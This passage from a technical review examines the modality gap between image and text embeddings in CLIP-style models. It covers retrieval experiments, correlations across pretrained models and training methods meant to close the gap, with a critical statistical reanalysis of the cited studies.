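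A value above 1 does more than undo the rescaling. CLIP's images and texts have coordinates of opposite sign along the gap, so a candidate far out along it scored lower before projection. Projection removes that penalty, and the correction restores much of it. A candidate's position along the gap evidently helps to rank it, although the average offset between the modalities does not.

Sharma and Saxena found that reducing the gap did improve retrieval when images and texts were ranked in one list. They measured this with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the relevant items are at the top of the first ten results. In their main test, the only relevant items belonged to the other modality from the query. The unchanged models scored 0.0002 because items of the query's own modality filled the top of the list. Projection raised the score to 0.216 and full centring to 0.242. Deleting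 the second principal direction gave only 0.001, and deleting random directions changed nothing, so the improvement came specifically from the gap direction.

The near-zero starting point partly results from the test's design, because no item in the query's own modality counted as relevant. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic collection, their benchmark MixBench, which contains equal numbers of images, texts and image-text documents. The queries are texts. Their method, GR-CLIP, is full centring. They estimated the means on training data from several datasets and used separate means for queries and text documents, because queries are usually shorter.

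GR-CLIP raised the average NDCG@10 across the four parts of MixBench from 0.45 to 0.59 for a base-size CLIP and from 0.41 to 0.67 for a SigLIP model. All five of the tested models improved on each part.

In a simpler experiment that isolates the cause, Li and colleagues replaced a growing share of a collection of text documents with screenshots of the same text. The content stayed the same, so a model without a modality bias should have performed about equally well throughout. CLIP's score was 0.22 with texts only and 0.02 when 99% of the documents were screenshots, but 0.36 when all of them were. The score recovered, even though the gap remained, because the last few texts were gone. They had ranked above the relevant screenshots because the query was also a text.

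To confirm this, they gave every screenshot a similarity of zero, which forced the screenshots below the texts. The resulting curve closely matched CLIP's own curve, which GR-CLIP largely flattened. They found the same pattern with video and audio.

The gap also causes problems for documents that contain both an image and a text. Li and colleagues represented each such document by a weighted average of its two embeddings. With ordinary CLIP, the best results usually came from using only the image or only the text, but after full centring, a mixture of the two worked best.

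### When accuracy stays the same

Chowers and colleagues report that closing the gap makes answers more robust without changing accuracy on unperturbed data. The losses above came from a different operation, so the two results are compatible. The table compares the methods by the part of the score change that differs between classes, before any rescaling. In the table, $\bar{\beta}$ is the average image coordinate along the gap, and $\beta_c$ is the coordinate of prototype $c$. The accuracy figures come from different models and datasets.

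| Operation | Embeddings moved | Change that differs between classes | Rescaled afterwards | Zero-shot accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to the midpoint (Sato and colleagues) | both | $-\tfrac{1}{2}\,g\cdot t_c$ | yes | −15.1 |
| Fixed offset (Sharma and Saxena) | images | $-\bar{\beta}\,\beta_c$ | no | −2.06 |
| Full centring (Sharma and Saxena) | both | $-\bar{x}\cdot t_c$ | yes | +2.47 |
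| Perpendicular shift (Chowers and colleagues) | texts | none | no | 0 |

The perpendicular shift moves the text embeddings only along a direction in which all class prototypes have the same coordinate, so accuracy stays the same by construction.

The full gap vector would be equally harmless if all prototypes had the same coordinate along it, but Sharma and Saxena's results show that they do not. If the coordinates were equal, the fixed offset would have changed every class's score by the same amount and left every prediction unchanged, but more than a quarter of predictions changed.

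Chowers and colleagues found no consistent pattern in performance when they moved the text embeddings along the uncorrected gap vector. Some models classified ImageNet images slightly better with a larger gap, and some did best at COCO retrieval with the gap unchanged.

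## Comparisons across pretrained models

Shifting a trained model's embeddings can't show whether models that finish training with a smaller gap perform better. Any such relationship seems loose, since OpenAI's base and large CLIP models have the same centre distance on COCO (0.82), but the large one is about 12 points more accurate on ImageNet.

Schrodi and colleagues looked for a relationship between the modality gap and downstream performance across 98 models. They started with 112 models from the OpenCLIP collection, which includes OpenAI's CLIP, SigLIP and many open reimplementations. They removed models fine-tuned for a particular dataset, earlier checkpoints of the same training run, and models with a recall at 1 below 5% on COCO, which they took as a sign that something had failed. They then measured the remaining models' image-to-text retrieval on COCO and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

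The table gives Kendall's tau between performance and five properties of the models. "Medium" models were trained on at most 140 million pairs, and "large" models on more. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Property | COCO, medium | COCO, large | ImageNet, medium | ImageNet, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre distance | 0.17 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.28* |
| RMG | 0.08 | −0.01 | −0.11 | 0.17* |
| Model size | −0.35 | 0.58* | −0.50* | 0.62* |
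| Embedding size | 0.26 | 0.62* | 0.32 | 0.67* |
| Dataset size | −0.13 | 0.25* | −0.03 | 0.21* |

Kendall's tau compares the models two at a time. A value of 0.28 means that the model with the larger gap is more accurate in 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For embedding size, tau is 0.67, which means that the model with the larger embedding is more accurate in 83% of pairs.

A larger gap is therefore associated, if anything, with slightly better performance. Schrodi and colleagues say that model, embedding and dataset size all correlate with performance more strongly than the gap does. Among the large-data models, this is true of model and embedding size but not of dataset size, which correlates less strongly with ImageNet accuracy (0.21) than the centre distance does (0.28).

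The medium-data columns are weak evidence. Their tau of −0.35 is not significant but would be with 20 models, so the group must have fewer than 20. The 5% rule also selects models by the outcome under study. Some of the weakest models in the collection have unusually small gaps, and keeping them would have made a large gap look better.

### What a confounder would have to do

Schrodi and colleagues do not conclude that a large gap helps. They suspect that larger models have both larger gaps and higher accuracy. The partial version of Kendall's tau shows how strong that link would need to be. With $g$ for the gap, $a$ for accuracy and $e$ for embedding size, the correlation between gap and accuracy after allowing for embedding size is

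$$\tau_{ga\cdot e} = \frac{\tau_{ga} - \tau_{ge}\,\tau_{ae}}{\sqrt{(1-\tau_{ge}^2)(1-\tau_{ae}^2)}}$$

For ImageNet and the large-data models, $\tau_{ga}$ is 0.28 and $\tau_{ae}$ is 0.67, so the partial correlation is zero if $\tau_{ge}$, the correlation between gap and embedding size, is 0.42. If $\tau_{ge}$ is higher, the partial correlation is negative, meaning that a smaller gap goes with better performance among models of similar embedding size. A value of 0.42 is plausible, but the published table doesn't include $\tau_{ge}$.

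### Models with the same training data

Schrodi and colleagues repeated the comparison within each training dataset that had at least seven models, instead of adjusting for size. Five datasets qualified, with 58 models in total. LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B are open collections of web images with their texts, and DataComp-1B is more heavily filtered than the other two. P-values are in brackets.

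| Training data | Models | COCO, centre distance | ImageNet, centre distance | COCO, RMG | ImageNet, RMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-1B | 10 | 0.33 (0.22) | 0.73 (0.003) | 0.24 (0.38) | 0.64 (0.01) |
| LAION-400M | 7 | −0.62 (0.07) | −0.71 (0.03) | −0.62 (0.07) | −0.71 (0.03) |
| LAION-2B | 20 | −0.19 (0.26) | −0.06 (0.74) | −0.26 (0.11) | −0.17 (0.32) |
| OpenAI's data | 12 | 0.24 (0.30) | 0.40 (0.08) | −0.14 (0.55) | 0.30 (0.20) |
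| WebLI | 9 | −0.50 (0.07) | −0.33 (0.26) | −0.61 (0.02) | −0.50 (0.07) |

Six of the ten correlations between centre distance and performance are negative, as are seven of the ten between RMG and performance. Schrodi and colleagues see these as "weak indications" that models with a smaller gap perform better, and they call the gap "a problem worth fighting". They also warn that the groups are small and that the results should be taken with "a grain of salt".

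The signs alone are poor evidence, because ten coin tosses give six or more heads 38% of the time and seven or more 17% of the time. The ten results also aren't independent, since the COCO and ImageNet columns describe the same models. For the centre distance, both columns have the same sign in every dataset, so the count amounts to three datasets against two.

The p-values also give the argument little support. Five of the 20 are below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about one, but two of those five are for positive correlations. A common correction for multiple tests divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0025, and no result meets it. If only the ten tests of the centre distance count, the threshold is 0.005 and one result meets it, the DataComp-1B correlation of +0.73, but its sign is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

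The individual correlations are also fragile because the groups are small. The seven LAION-400M models form only 21 pairs, and a single pair accounts for the difference between the correlations of −0.71 on ImageNet (p = 0.03) and −0.62 on COCO (p = 0.07). To be significant, a correlation must be at least 0.71 in magnitude with seven models and about 0.33 with 20, so a modest true relationship could easily go undetected in all five groups.

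The groups are more informative together than separately. The five correlations for centre distance average −0.15 on COCO and 0.00 on ImageNet, and those for RMG average −0.28 and −0.09. A combined test that counts pairs only within each dataset gives a p-value of about 0.03 for RMG on COCO and p-values above 0.3 in the other three cases.

RMG on COCO is thus the best support for Schrodi and colleagues' conclusion. But unlike the centre distance, RMG depends on how close each image is to its own caption, as does retrieval on the same images. A correlation between RMG and retrieval may therefore reflect good matching rather than a small distance between the centres.

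A more basic problem is that the analysis holds the training dataset constant, but the models within each of the five groups still differ in size. Among the large-data models, dataset size had a much weaker correlation with performance than model or embedding size. A positive correlation between gap and performance within a group could therefore mean that its larger models happen to have larger gaps, and a negative one that they happen to have smaller gaps.

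Schrodi and colleagues are less definite elsewhere. They conclude that other factors typically overshadow the gap's effect, and in discussing their experiment with shifted concept vectors, they write that the gap does not limit the performance of pretrained models.

### Two families in one group

The DataComp-1B models are the clearest exception to the expected pattern. They include both ordinary CLIP models and CLIP-A models, which combine larger encoders with fewer tokens (the pieces into which a model divides an image or a text). CLIP-A's training shrinks or masks the images and shortens the captions. Schrodi and colleagues attribute the exception to these shorter captions, which leave out more of what the images show and so widen the gap, while performance still improves.

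When the models were separated by family on COCO, tau for the centre distance fell from 0.33 across the whole group to 0.0 among CLIP models and −0.6 among CLIP-A models. The reported p-values, 1.0 and 0.136, are consistent with four CLIP and six CLIP-A models. Both subgroups are too small to support a firm conclusion, since even a perfect ranking of four models would have a p-value of 0.08.

The counts of pairs support their explanation for COCO. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a tau of 0.33 means that the model with the larger gap has better retrieval in 30 of them. Only six of those 30 are among the 21 pairs within a family. The other 24 must be all 24 pairs that match a CLIP model with a CLIP-A model. Every CLIP-A model therefore has both a larger gap and better retrieval than every ordinary CLIP model, and this difference between the families reverses the sign of the correlation.

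The same arithmetic shows that this explanation is not enough for ImageNet, where the correlation was much stronger. A tau of 0.73 means that the model with the larger gap is more accurate in 39 of the 45 pairs. Only 24 pairs compare models from different families, so at least 15 of the 39 must come from the 21 pairs within families. A larger gap therefore mostly goes with higher ImageNet accuracy even among models from the same family.

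Differences in size within the families may be responsible. For models trained on DataComp-1B, OpenCLIP lists accuracies of 79.2% for an ordinary large CLIP, and 81.8% and 83.1% for two CLIP-A models with larger encoders and higher image resolution. The two CLIP-A models also differ from each other in encoder size.

### One set of models, two signs

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, trained CLIP models that differ more systematically and show how confounding works. To study how the choice of training data affects CLIP, they collected CommonPool, a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from a public archive of web pages, and trained models at four scales. Each scale fixes the architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples seen, so models at the same scale differ only in their data. From the smallest scale to the largest, the pool grows a thousandfold, training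 compute grows about ten thousandfold, and the image encoder grows from a base to a large Vision Transformer.

At each scale, one model was trained on the whole pool and others on filtered versions. The basic filter keeps English captions above a minimum length and images above a minimum size. The text filter keeps captions that contain ImageNet class names, and the image filter keeps images similar to those in ImageNet. The last two filters use an existing CLIP model to measure how well each image matches its caption. One follows LAION-2B's filtering method and also requires English captions, and the other keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity.

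Schrodi and colleagues measured the gap in these models. On COCO, the centre distance for models trained on unfiltered data rises from 0.73 at the small scale to 0.77 at the medium and 0.90 at the large. Filtering the small pool reduces it to between 0.35 and 0.52. The table lists their centre distances on ImageNet alongside the zero-shot accuracies that Gadre and colleagues report.

| Filter | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
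|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805, 2.5% | 0.837, 17.6% | 0.947, 45.9% | 0.961, 72.3% |
| Basic | 0.525, 3.8% | 0.735, 22.6% | 0.915, 51.6% | – |
| Text | 0.516, 4.6% | 0.745, 25.5% | 0.920, 56.1% | – |
| Image | 0.300, 4.3% | 0.701, 26.8% | 0.911, 57.2% | – |
| LAION-2B recipe | 0.300, 3.1% | 0.514, 23.0% | 0.792, 55.3% | 0.935, 75.5% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.491, 5.1% | 0.681, 27.3% | 0.843, 57.8% | 0.950, 76.4% |

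Reading along a row, the gap and accuracy rise together. Reading down a column, the model trained on unfiltered data always has the largest gap and the lowest accuracy. Kendall's tau for the same 21 models therefore depends on which of them are compared:

| Models compared | Gap and accuracy on ImageNet | Gap on COCO and average retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | +0.59 | +0.52 |
| Small scale (6) | −0.28 | +0.07 |
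| Medium scale (6) | −0.47 | −0.28 |
| Large scale (6) | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Extra-large scale (3) | −0.33 | −1.00 |

The retrieval score averages three datasets, including COCO. Across all the models, a larger gap goes with higher ImageNet accuracy, but among models at the same scale it goes with lower accuracy. We can't infer from either correlation that the gap affects accuracy, because scale and filtering both change accuracy in other ways. Going from the small to the medium scale gives the same architecture ten times as many examples, and going from medium to large also changes the architecture.

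Comparing models at one scale removes those differences but not the effects of filtering. The text and image filters select data that resemble ImageNet, which can raise ImageNet accuracy regardless of the gap. At the large scale, the text filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 56.1% but lowered the average retrieval score from 0.419 to 0.352. The centre distance on COCO fell only slightly, from 0.898 to 0.892.

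Filtering also makes training repeat each example more often, because the number of examples seen stays fixed. At the small scale, a model trained on the unfiltered pool sees each pair once, while a model trained only on the pairs that pass the LAION-2B recipe sees each one about ten times.

Much of the negative correlation comes from the unfiltered models. Without them, 31 of the 48 pairs that compare models at the same scale remain. On ImageNet, the model with the smaller gap is more accurate in 16 of these pairs and less accurate in 14, and the gaps are equal in one. So filtering the data usually shrinks the gap and raises accuracy, but the size of the gap is almost useless for judging which filter is better. At all four scales, the LAION-2B recipe produces a model with a smaller gap but lower accuracy than the CLIP-similarity filter does.

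### What a useful predictor would need

The gap is useful as a predictor only if it adds to what is already known about a model. In all 162 pairs of CommonPool models from different scales, the model from the larger scale is more accurate on ImageNet, so scale alone is enough to rank them. The gap can only help with the 48 pairs at the same scale, and there it mainly indicates whether someone filtered the data, which is usually known too.

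A sound test would therefore first predict accuracy from model size, embedding size, training data and computation, then add the gap as a predictor and see whether the error falls. The error must be measured on new models, which should also come from training families not used to fit the prediction, since two CLIP-A models resemble each other in many ways besides their gap. Sharma and Saxena's test of their geometric account on one new model had this form, but it concerned the effect of changing that model's embeddings.

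Gadre and colleagues found that the ranking of data filters at one scale predicts their ranking at another, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 depending on the two scales. A small training run is thus a good guide to which data will work best in a large one. To improve on this demanding baseline, the modality gap at the small scale would have to predict the best training data more accurately, or about as well with less compute.

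The relationship should also hold on more than one task. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2023) compares OpenAI's large CLIP with a model of the same architecture trained on LAION-2B. Their ImageNet accuracies are almost equal, at 75.5% and 75.2%, but recall at 5 for image retrieval on COCO is 61.1% for OpenAI's model and 71.1% for the LAION-2B model. A single number per model cannot account for both the similar accuracies and the 10-point difference in recall.

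Across the models of Gadre and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.99 with average performance over all 38 test datasets, but its correlation with performance on individual datasets varies widely and is sometimes negative. A measure that predicts ImageNet accuracy well may therefore not predict performance on the dataset a user cares about.

Researchers choosing between pretrained models have used more detailed measures than the distance between two averages. *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2024) introduces VEGA, a score for ranking models on a new task whose images have no labels. The score is based on the idea that in a well-trained model, images should cluster tightly around the text for their class. Such clustering is closer to what zero-shot classification requires than a small distance between centres.

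*Rethinking Model Selection in VLM Through the Lens of Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* addresses a different choice, which image encoder to build into a larger vision-language model. Across more than 60 full training runs, an encoder's size and zero-shot accuracy correlated only weakly to moderately with the finished model's performance, so size is not always a strong baseline. The paper instead proposes the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances among items in one modality with the distances among items in the other. Shifting every image embedding by the same vector leaves those distances unchanged, so the measure ignores the offset between the centres.

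## Models trained to have a smaller gap

Researchers who train their own models can hold constant much of what varies between published ones, such as encoder size and training data. But a new loss, temperature or architecture changes other things besides the gap, including how evenly the embeddings spread (uniformity), how close matched pairs lie, and how strongly training penalises mismatched pairs that are similar. Uniformity is the most serious alternative explanation for a change in accuracy, because several methods improve it while shrinking the gap.

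### Temperature control and swapped coordinates

The largest set of such models comes from Yaras and colleagues, who trained 26 versions of CLIP from scratch on COCO. All have a ResNet-50 image encoder and were trained for 100 epochs, and each result is an average over three runs. The baseline learns its temperature, as CLIP does. Because the gap closes more slowly as the temperature falls, many of the other versions keep the temperature higher by fixing it, raising it steadily or learning it more slowly.

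Another group of models is trained by swapping embedding coordinates within matched pairs before calculating the loss. For each coordinate, the image and its caption exchange values with probability 1/2. Suppose every image has the value $a$ on some axis and every caption has $-a$. In ordinary training, this offset adds $-a^2$ to all similarities, which leaves the loss unchanged. With swaps, it still adds $-a^2$ for every matched pair, but for mismatched pairs it adds $a^2$ as often as $-a^2$, which averages to zero. The offset therefore makes matched pairs less similar relative to mismatched ones, so removing it lowers the loss.

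The table shows nine of the 26 versions. The two classification tests use CIFAR-10, and the retrieval test measures recall at 1 for finding COCO images from captions. The uniformity score ranges from −1.41, when all embeddings coincide, to 0, when they are spread evenly, so higher is better.

| Training | Centre distance | Uniformity | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
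| Learned temperature (baseline) | 0.294 | −1.165 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 68.2 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0.669 | −1.214 | 18.5 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Fixed at 0.04 | 0.122 | −1.183 | 14.4 | 62.0 | 73.4 |
| Fixed at 0.07 | 0.033 | −1.246 | 11.8 | 49.6 | 75.5 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.019 | −1.251 | 10.4 | 48.3 | 66.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 0.008 | −1.255 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 24.0 |
| Raised from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.088 | −1.108 | 17.2 | 67.5 | 75.7 |
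| Swaps in 1% of training | 0.095 | −1.181 | 15.7 | 64.3 | 69.4 |
| Swaps throughout training | 0.028 | −1.317 | 14.4 | 39.7 | 47.2 |

Yaras and colleagues conclude that closing the gap improves retrieval. The temperature experiments support this for fixed temperatures from 0.01 to 0.07. As the temperature rises over this range, the gap shrinks and retrieval improves at every step. At higher temperatures, retrieval collapses while the gap stays near zero.

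In the swapping experiments, by contrast, retrieval falls as the gap shrinks. As the share of training with swaps rises from 0.1% to 100%, the gap falls from 0.225 to 0.028 and retrieval falls at every step, from 69.7% to 47.2%. Swapping throughout training and fixing the temperature at 0.07 produce almost the same gap, but their retrieval scores differ by 28 points, so the size of the gap can't determine retrieval here.

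The baseline is also easy to beat, since 18 of the 25 alternatives retrieve images better. These include four that widened the gap and four that left it almost unchanged, at 0.284 to 0.289. Part of the improvement from temperature control must therefore come from something other than a smaller gap.

Seven of the models were also tested on MMVP-VLM, which is harder. Each item has two images that differ in one visual detail, such as the direction an animal faces, and the model must match both to their captions.

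| Training | Centre distance | MMVP-VLM score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Learned temperature | 0.294 | 14.3 |
| Raised from 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.198 | 14.1 |
| Raised from 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.137 | 14.3 |
| Fixed at 0.04 | 0.122 | 11.9 |
| Raised from 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.088 | 13.1 |
| Fixed at 0.07 | 0.033 | 14.1 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.019 | 14.8 |

The gap shrinks by more than 90% from top to bottom, while the score dips and then ends half a point higher than it started. Over three runs of 135 items, half a point is two more correct answers out of 405. If the task is to choose the right caption for each image, random guessing would score 25%, so these models are too weak for the test to provide much evidence about the gap.

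### Uniformity as a rival predictor

For classification, Yaras and colleagues conclude that uniformity matters and the gap has no obvious effect. The Kendall's tau values across their models are less clear-cut. The last two columns leave out the five models with the smallest gaps, which also have the worst uniformity. These are the models with temperatures fixed at 0.1 or more and the one with swaps throughout.

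| Test | Centre distance, all 26 | Uniformity, all 26 | Centre distance, 21 models | Uniformity, 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | +0.44 | +0.48 | +0.23 | +0.35 |
| Linear probe | +0.55 | +0.59 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Image retrieval | +0.20 | +0.46 | −0.20 | +0.20 |

Better uniformity correlates with better classification, but a larger gap does too, almost as strongly. This is probably because a low temperature keeps the gap from closing and also forces the model to distinguish similar items. For retrieval, the sign of the correlation with the gap depends on whether the five extreme models are included, and the correlation is weak even without them.

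The zero-shot results deserve little weight. The 26 models score between 10.4% and 19.5% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The paper's appendix also gives the prompt as "A photo of the number [NUMBER]", which suits handwritten digits, not the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. If the models were really tested with this prompt, that would help explain the near-chance scores. The linear probe results are better evidence because they don't depend on prompts.

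Fahim and colleagues targeted uniformity directly with two new losses. Both spread the embeddings within each modality, and one also pushes images away from the wrong captions. These losses cut the reported gap on COCO from 0.66 to 0.08 and 0.14, although the temperature stayed fixed at 0.01. Retrieval stayed level or declined slightly. Recall at 1 for finding captions was 28% with the ordinary loss and 26% with the loss that gave the smallest gap.

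Zero-shot accuracy rose a little. For the version with the smallest gap, the changes were:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Textures | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76 | 32 | 13 | 10 | 42 |
| With alignment and uniformity within each modality | 78 | 33 | 14 | 10 | 48 |

The average gain is two points, and more than half of it comes from Caltech101, a collection of object photographs. The procedure had also badly damaged the model, which scores 13% on ImageNet, compared with about 63% for a normal base-size CLIP. Fahim and colleagues had replaced CLIP's final projection layers with random ones to reduce the embeddings to 128 dimensions, then relearned those layers from COCO alone. A method that helps this damaged model recover may not improve an intact CLIP.

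The experiments give some reason to attribute the better accuracy to uniformity rather than to a smaller gap. Of the two new versions, the one that also pushes images away from wrong captions had the higher zero-shot accuracy on average. Its images were more evenly spread, but its gap was larger. In 32 dimensions, its gap was about the same as the ordinary loss's (0.12 against 0.10, within the margin of error), and it still classified better.

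### Shared encoders and separated images

Eslami and de Melo (2025), in *Mitigate the Gap*, changed both the architecture and the loss. Their model, AlignCLIP, uses one Transformer and one projection layer for images and texts, so that the two encoders can't drift apart as separate networks can. Its extra loss compares each image's similarity to its own caption with its similarity to other images:

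$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(D_{ij}\,x_i\cdot x_j/\tau)}$$

This loss penalises a gap directly. If every image-text similarity falls by 0.3, CLIP's own loss stays the same, but this one rises because it also compares those similarities with the similarities between images, which haven't changed. The weight $D_{ij}$ is 1 minus the similarity of the two images' captions, measured by a separate, already trained sentence encoder. It keeps the loss from pushing apart two photographs of the same kind of thing.

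The AlignCLIP paper compares CLIP, AlignCLIP and versions with only one of AlignCLIP's changes, all trained on CC12M with base-size encoders. It reports the average cosine similarity of matched pairs instead of the distance between centres. The classification columns show averages over ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers-102 and Stanford Cars.

| Model | Matched-pair similarity on COCO | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Caption retrieval on COCO, R@1 |
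|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.47 | 30.5 | 62.4 | 31.4 |
| Shared encoder only | 0.62 | 28.9 | 62.9 | 33.6 |
| Separation loss only | 0.64 | 30.9 | 66.1 | 33.7 |
| AlignCLIP (both) | 0.67 | 33.8 | 65.7 | 34.0 |

Retrieval improves in step with the similarity of matched pairs, but zero-shot accuracy does not. Sharing the encoder brought matched pairs much closer but lowered accuracy on four of the five datasets. Adding the separation loss then brought them only slightly closer but raised average accuracy by five points. With the smaller CC3M dataset, however, adding this loss raised matched-pair similarity on ImageNet from 0.45 to 0.63 but accuracy only from 17.4% to 17.6%.

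AlignCLIP's advantage over CLIP in zero-shot classification comes almost entirely from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where it gains about eight points each. It gains 1.4 points on ImageNet and nothing on Stanford Cars, and it loses 1.1 points on Flowers-102, although Eslami and de Melo describe it in the paper's text as best on all five datasets. That description fits the 2024 version of the paper, in which they reported a lower Flowers-102 score for the CLIP baseline (18.0% instead of 19.9%).

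Two further experiments suggest that the details of the separation loss matter more than how close the image and text embeddings are. Without the caption-based weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 69.4% to 64.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet stays at 32.8%. In the 2024 version, Eslami and de Melo also applied the loss to texts. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 69.3% when they separated only the images, 64.8% when they separated only the texts, and 66.4% when they separated both.

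The weights also add outside information, because the sentence encoder learned from other text which captions have similar meanings. The CLIP baseline didn't have this information. A fairer control would give it to CLIP in a form that doesn't penalise the gap.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, and there is a cheaper route. *Post-pre-training for Modality Alignment in Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2025) introduces CLIP-Refine, an extra round of training between pretraining and any fine-tuning for a particular task. One of its two loss terms pulls an image and its caption towards the same randomly drawn reference vector. If $r$ is that vector, drawn independently of the pair from a distribution with mean $m$, the expected penalty for an embedding $x$ is

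$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-r\|^2 = \|x-m\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

The first term moves both modalities towards the same centre on average, which shrinks the gap, but it doesn't place an image nearer to its own caption than to another. The second term does this by training the model to match a mixture of the correct answers and the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model. If the frozen copy gives the right caption a probability of 0.73, an equal mixture sets the target at 0.865.

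This second term could change accuracy by itself, because it exposes the model to more data and labels. A fair control would keep the term and drop only the random reference vectors.

### Better clustering without better retrieval

Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* that the gap matters for some tasks but not others. Retrieval only requires the right caption to rank first. Clustering pools images and texts and groups them by absolute distance, so an offset between the modalities can split a class in two.

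A short calculation shows the effect. Take the midpoint of each matched pair and move the image by $g/2$ and the caption by $-g/2$, where $g$ is perpendicular to the differences in content. The midpoint stays put, and the squared distance of each embedding from it grows by $\|g\|^2/4$. (The paper's derivation shifts both modalities by the same vector, which would leave the gap unchanged, but opposite shifts lead to the same kind of formula.)

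Grassucci and colleagues tested the idea by shifting the embeddings of a trained CLIP-style model for video clips with captions and sound. They scored clustering with the V-measure, which reaches 100 when the clusters match the classes exactly. Closing the gap raised the V-measure by 17.5 points and hardly changed retrieval. Since only the offset changed, this is good evidence that the gap itself harms clustering across modalities.

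They also designed a loss to close the gap during training. One term pulls the image and text embeddings of each matched pair together, and another spreads the pairs' midpoints evenly over the sphere. On COCO, they compared this loss with training that used a learned temperature and training that used a fixed one, which Yaras and colleagues had proposed as a remedy.

| Training | Centre distance | Matched-pair similarity | Retrieval, R@1 | V-measure |
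|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned temperature | 0.47 | 0.34 | 74.6 | 13.0 |
| Fixed temperature | 0.12 | 0.63 | 73.2 | 13.0 |
| New loss | 0.03 | 0.77 | 70.3 | 23.6 |

The new loss greatly improved clustering, but improvements in clustering were not proportional to the reduction in the gap. Fixing the temperature closed three quarters of the gap without improving the V-measure. The improvement from the new loss also transferred poorly. When Grassucci and colleagues applied the COCO models to OpenImages, another collection of photographs, the V-measure was 16.7 with the learned temperature, 13.5 with the fixed temperature and 17.2 with the new loss. The corresponding gaps were 0.46, 0.37 and 0.31.

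Retrieval on COCO fell by 4.3 points. Changes on the other datasets were small and went in both directions, for example from 82.0% to 82.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.2% to 32.8% on text-video retrieval. But COCO retrieval improved from 72.5% to 77.3% when an additional encoder that processes the image and text together scored the matches. Such a system doesn't rank candidates by cosine similarity, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary CLIP retrieval.

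This seems to contradict the finding of Yaras and colleagues that a smaller gap improves retrieval. The range of gaps can't explain the disagreement, because both studies used a fixed temperature to bring the gap on COCO to 0.12, yet recall rose by 5.2 points in theirs and fell by 1.4 in the other. Both studies also trained on COCO's image-caption pairs.

The starting point is the more likely reason. Yaras and colleagues trained from random weights, and most changes to their baseline improved it, regardless of their effect on the gap. Grassucci and colleagues started with a large pretrained image encoder and BERT, a pretrained language model, so a better temperature may have had less room to help. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by running the same set of temperatures from both starting points.

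Gupta, Reddy and colleagues (2026) also found no gain in image-text retrieval, in a comparison with much tighter controls. In *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations*, they froze FLAVA, a pretrained image-text model, and trained a small shared adapter on top of it. One version of the adapter produces embeddings of length 1, as CLIP does. The other produces lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, like probabilities, and compares them by half the sum of their absolute differences. Both versions use the same frozen encoders and have the same adapter size.

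With a linear adapter on COCO, the change cut the distance between centres from 0.647 to 0.021, but retrieval got worse. NDCG@10 fell from 0.711 to 0.691 for finding images and from 0.644 to 0.593 for finding captions. With a two-layer adapter, the distance fell from 0.411 to 0.012, and the scores dropped by less than 0.01.

Most of the fall in centre distance comes from a change of scale. Lists of many non-negative numbers that add up to 1 are usually short vectors, so all the distances between them are small. Gupta and colleagues therefore also divide the centre distance by the spread within each modality. On that measure, the gap fell by 35% with the linear adapter and 45% with the two-layer one, instead of 97%. They didn't test zero-shot classification.

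### Gap and uniformity held apart

The two properties are hard to separate because perfect uniformity closes the gap. If both modalities cover the sphere evenly, both centres lie at the origin. Yi and colleagues prove that if the encoders can place embeddings anywhere, the contrastive loss approaches its minimum only when both modalities cover the sphere evenly and each image is at the same point as its caption.

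A small gap doesn't guarantee good uniformity. Grassucci and colleagues showed this by training two ResNet-50 encoders on COCO with the term that pulls matched pairs together, once with and once without the term that spreads the midpoints.

| | Centre distance | Matched-pair similarity | Average similarity between texts | Average similarity between images | Image retrieval, R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
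| Without the spreading term | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.122 | 0.091 | 30.9 |
| With the spreading term | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 37.5 |

These average similarities are roughly the squared distances of the centres from the origin, so the first model's two centres lie about 0.35 and 0.30 from the origin, close to each other. In the second model, both centres are within 0.07 of the origin. The gaps are almost equal, but the second model, which is more uniform, scores 6.6 points higher on retrieval, even though its matched pairs are further apart. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that uniformity matters when the gap stays the same.

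For the opposite comparison, three of the models that Yaras and colleagues trained happen to have nearly the same uniformity and very different gaps.

| Training | Uniformity | Centre distance | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
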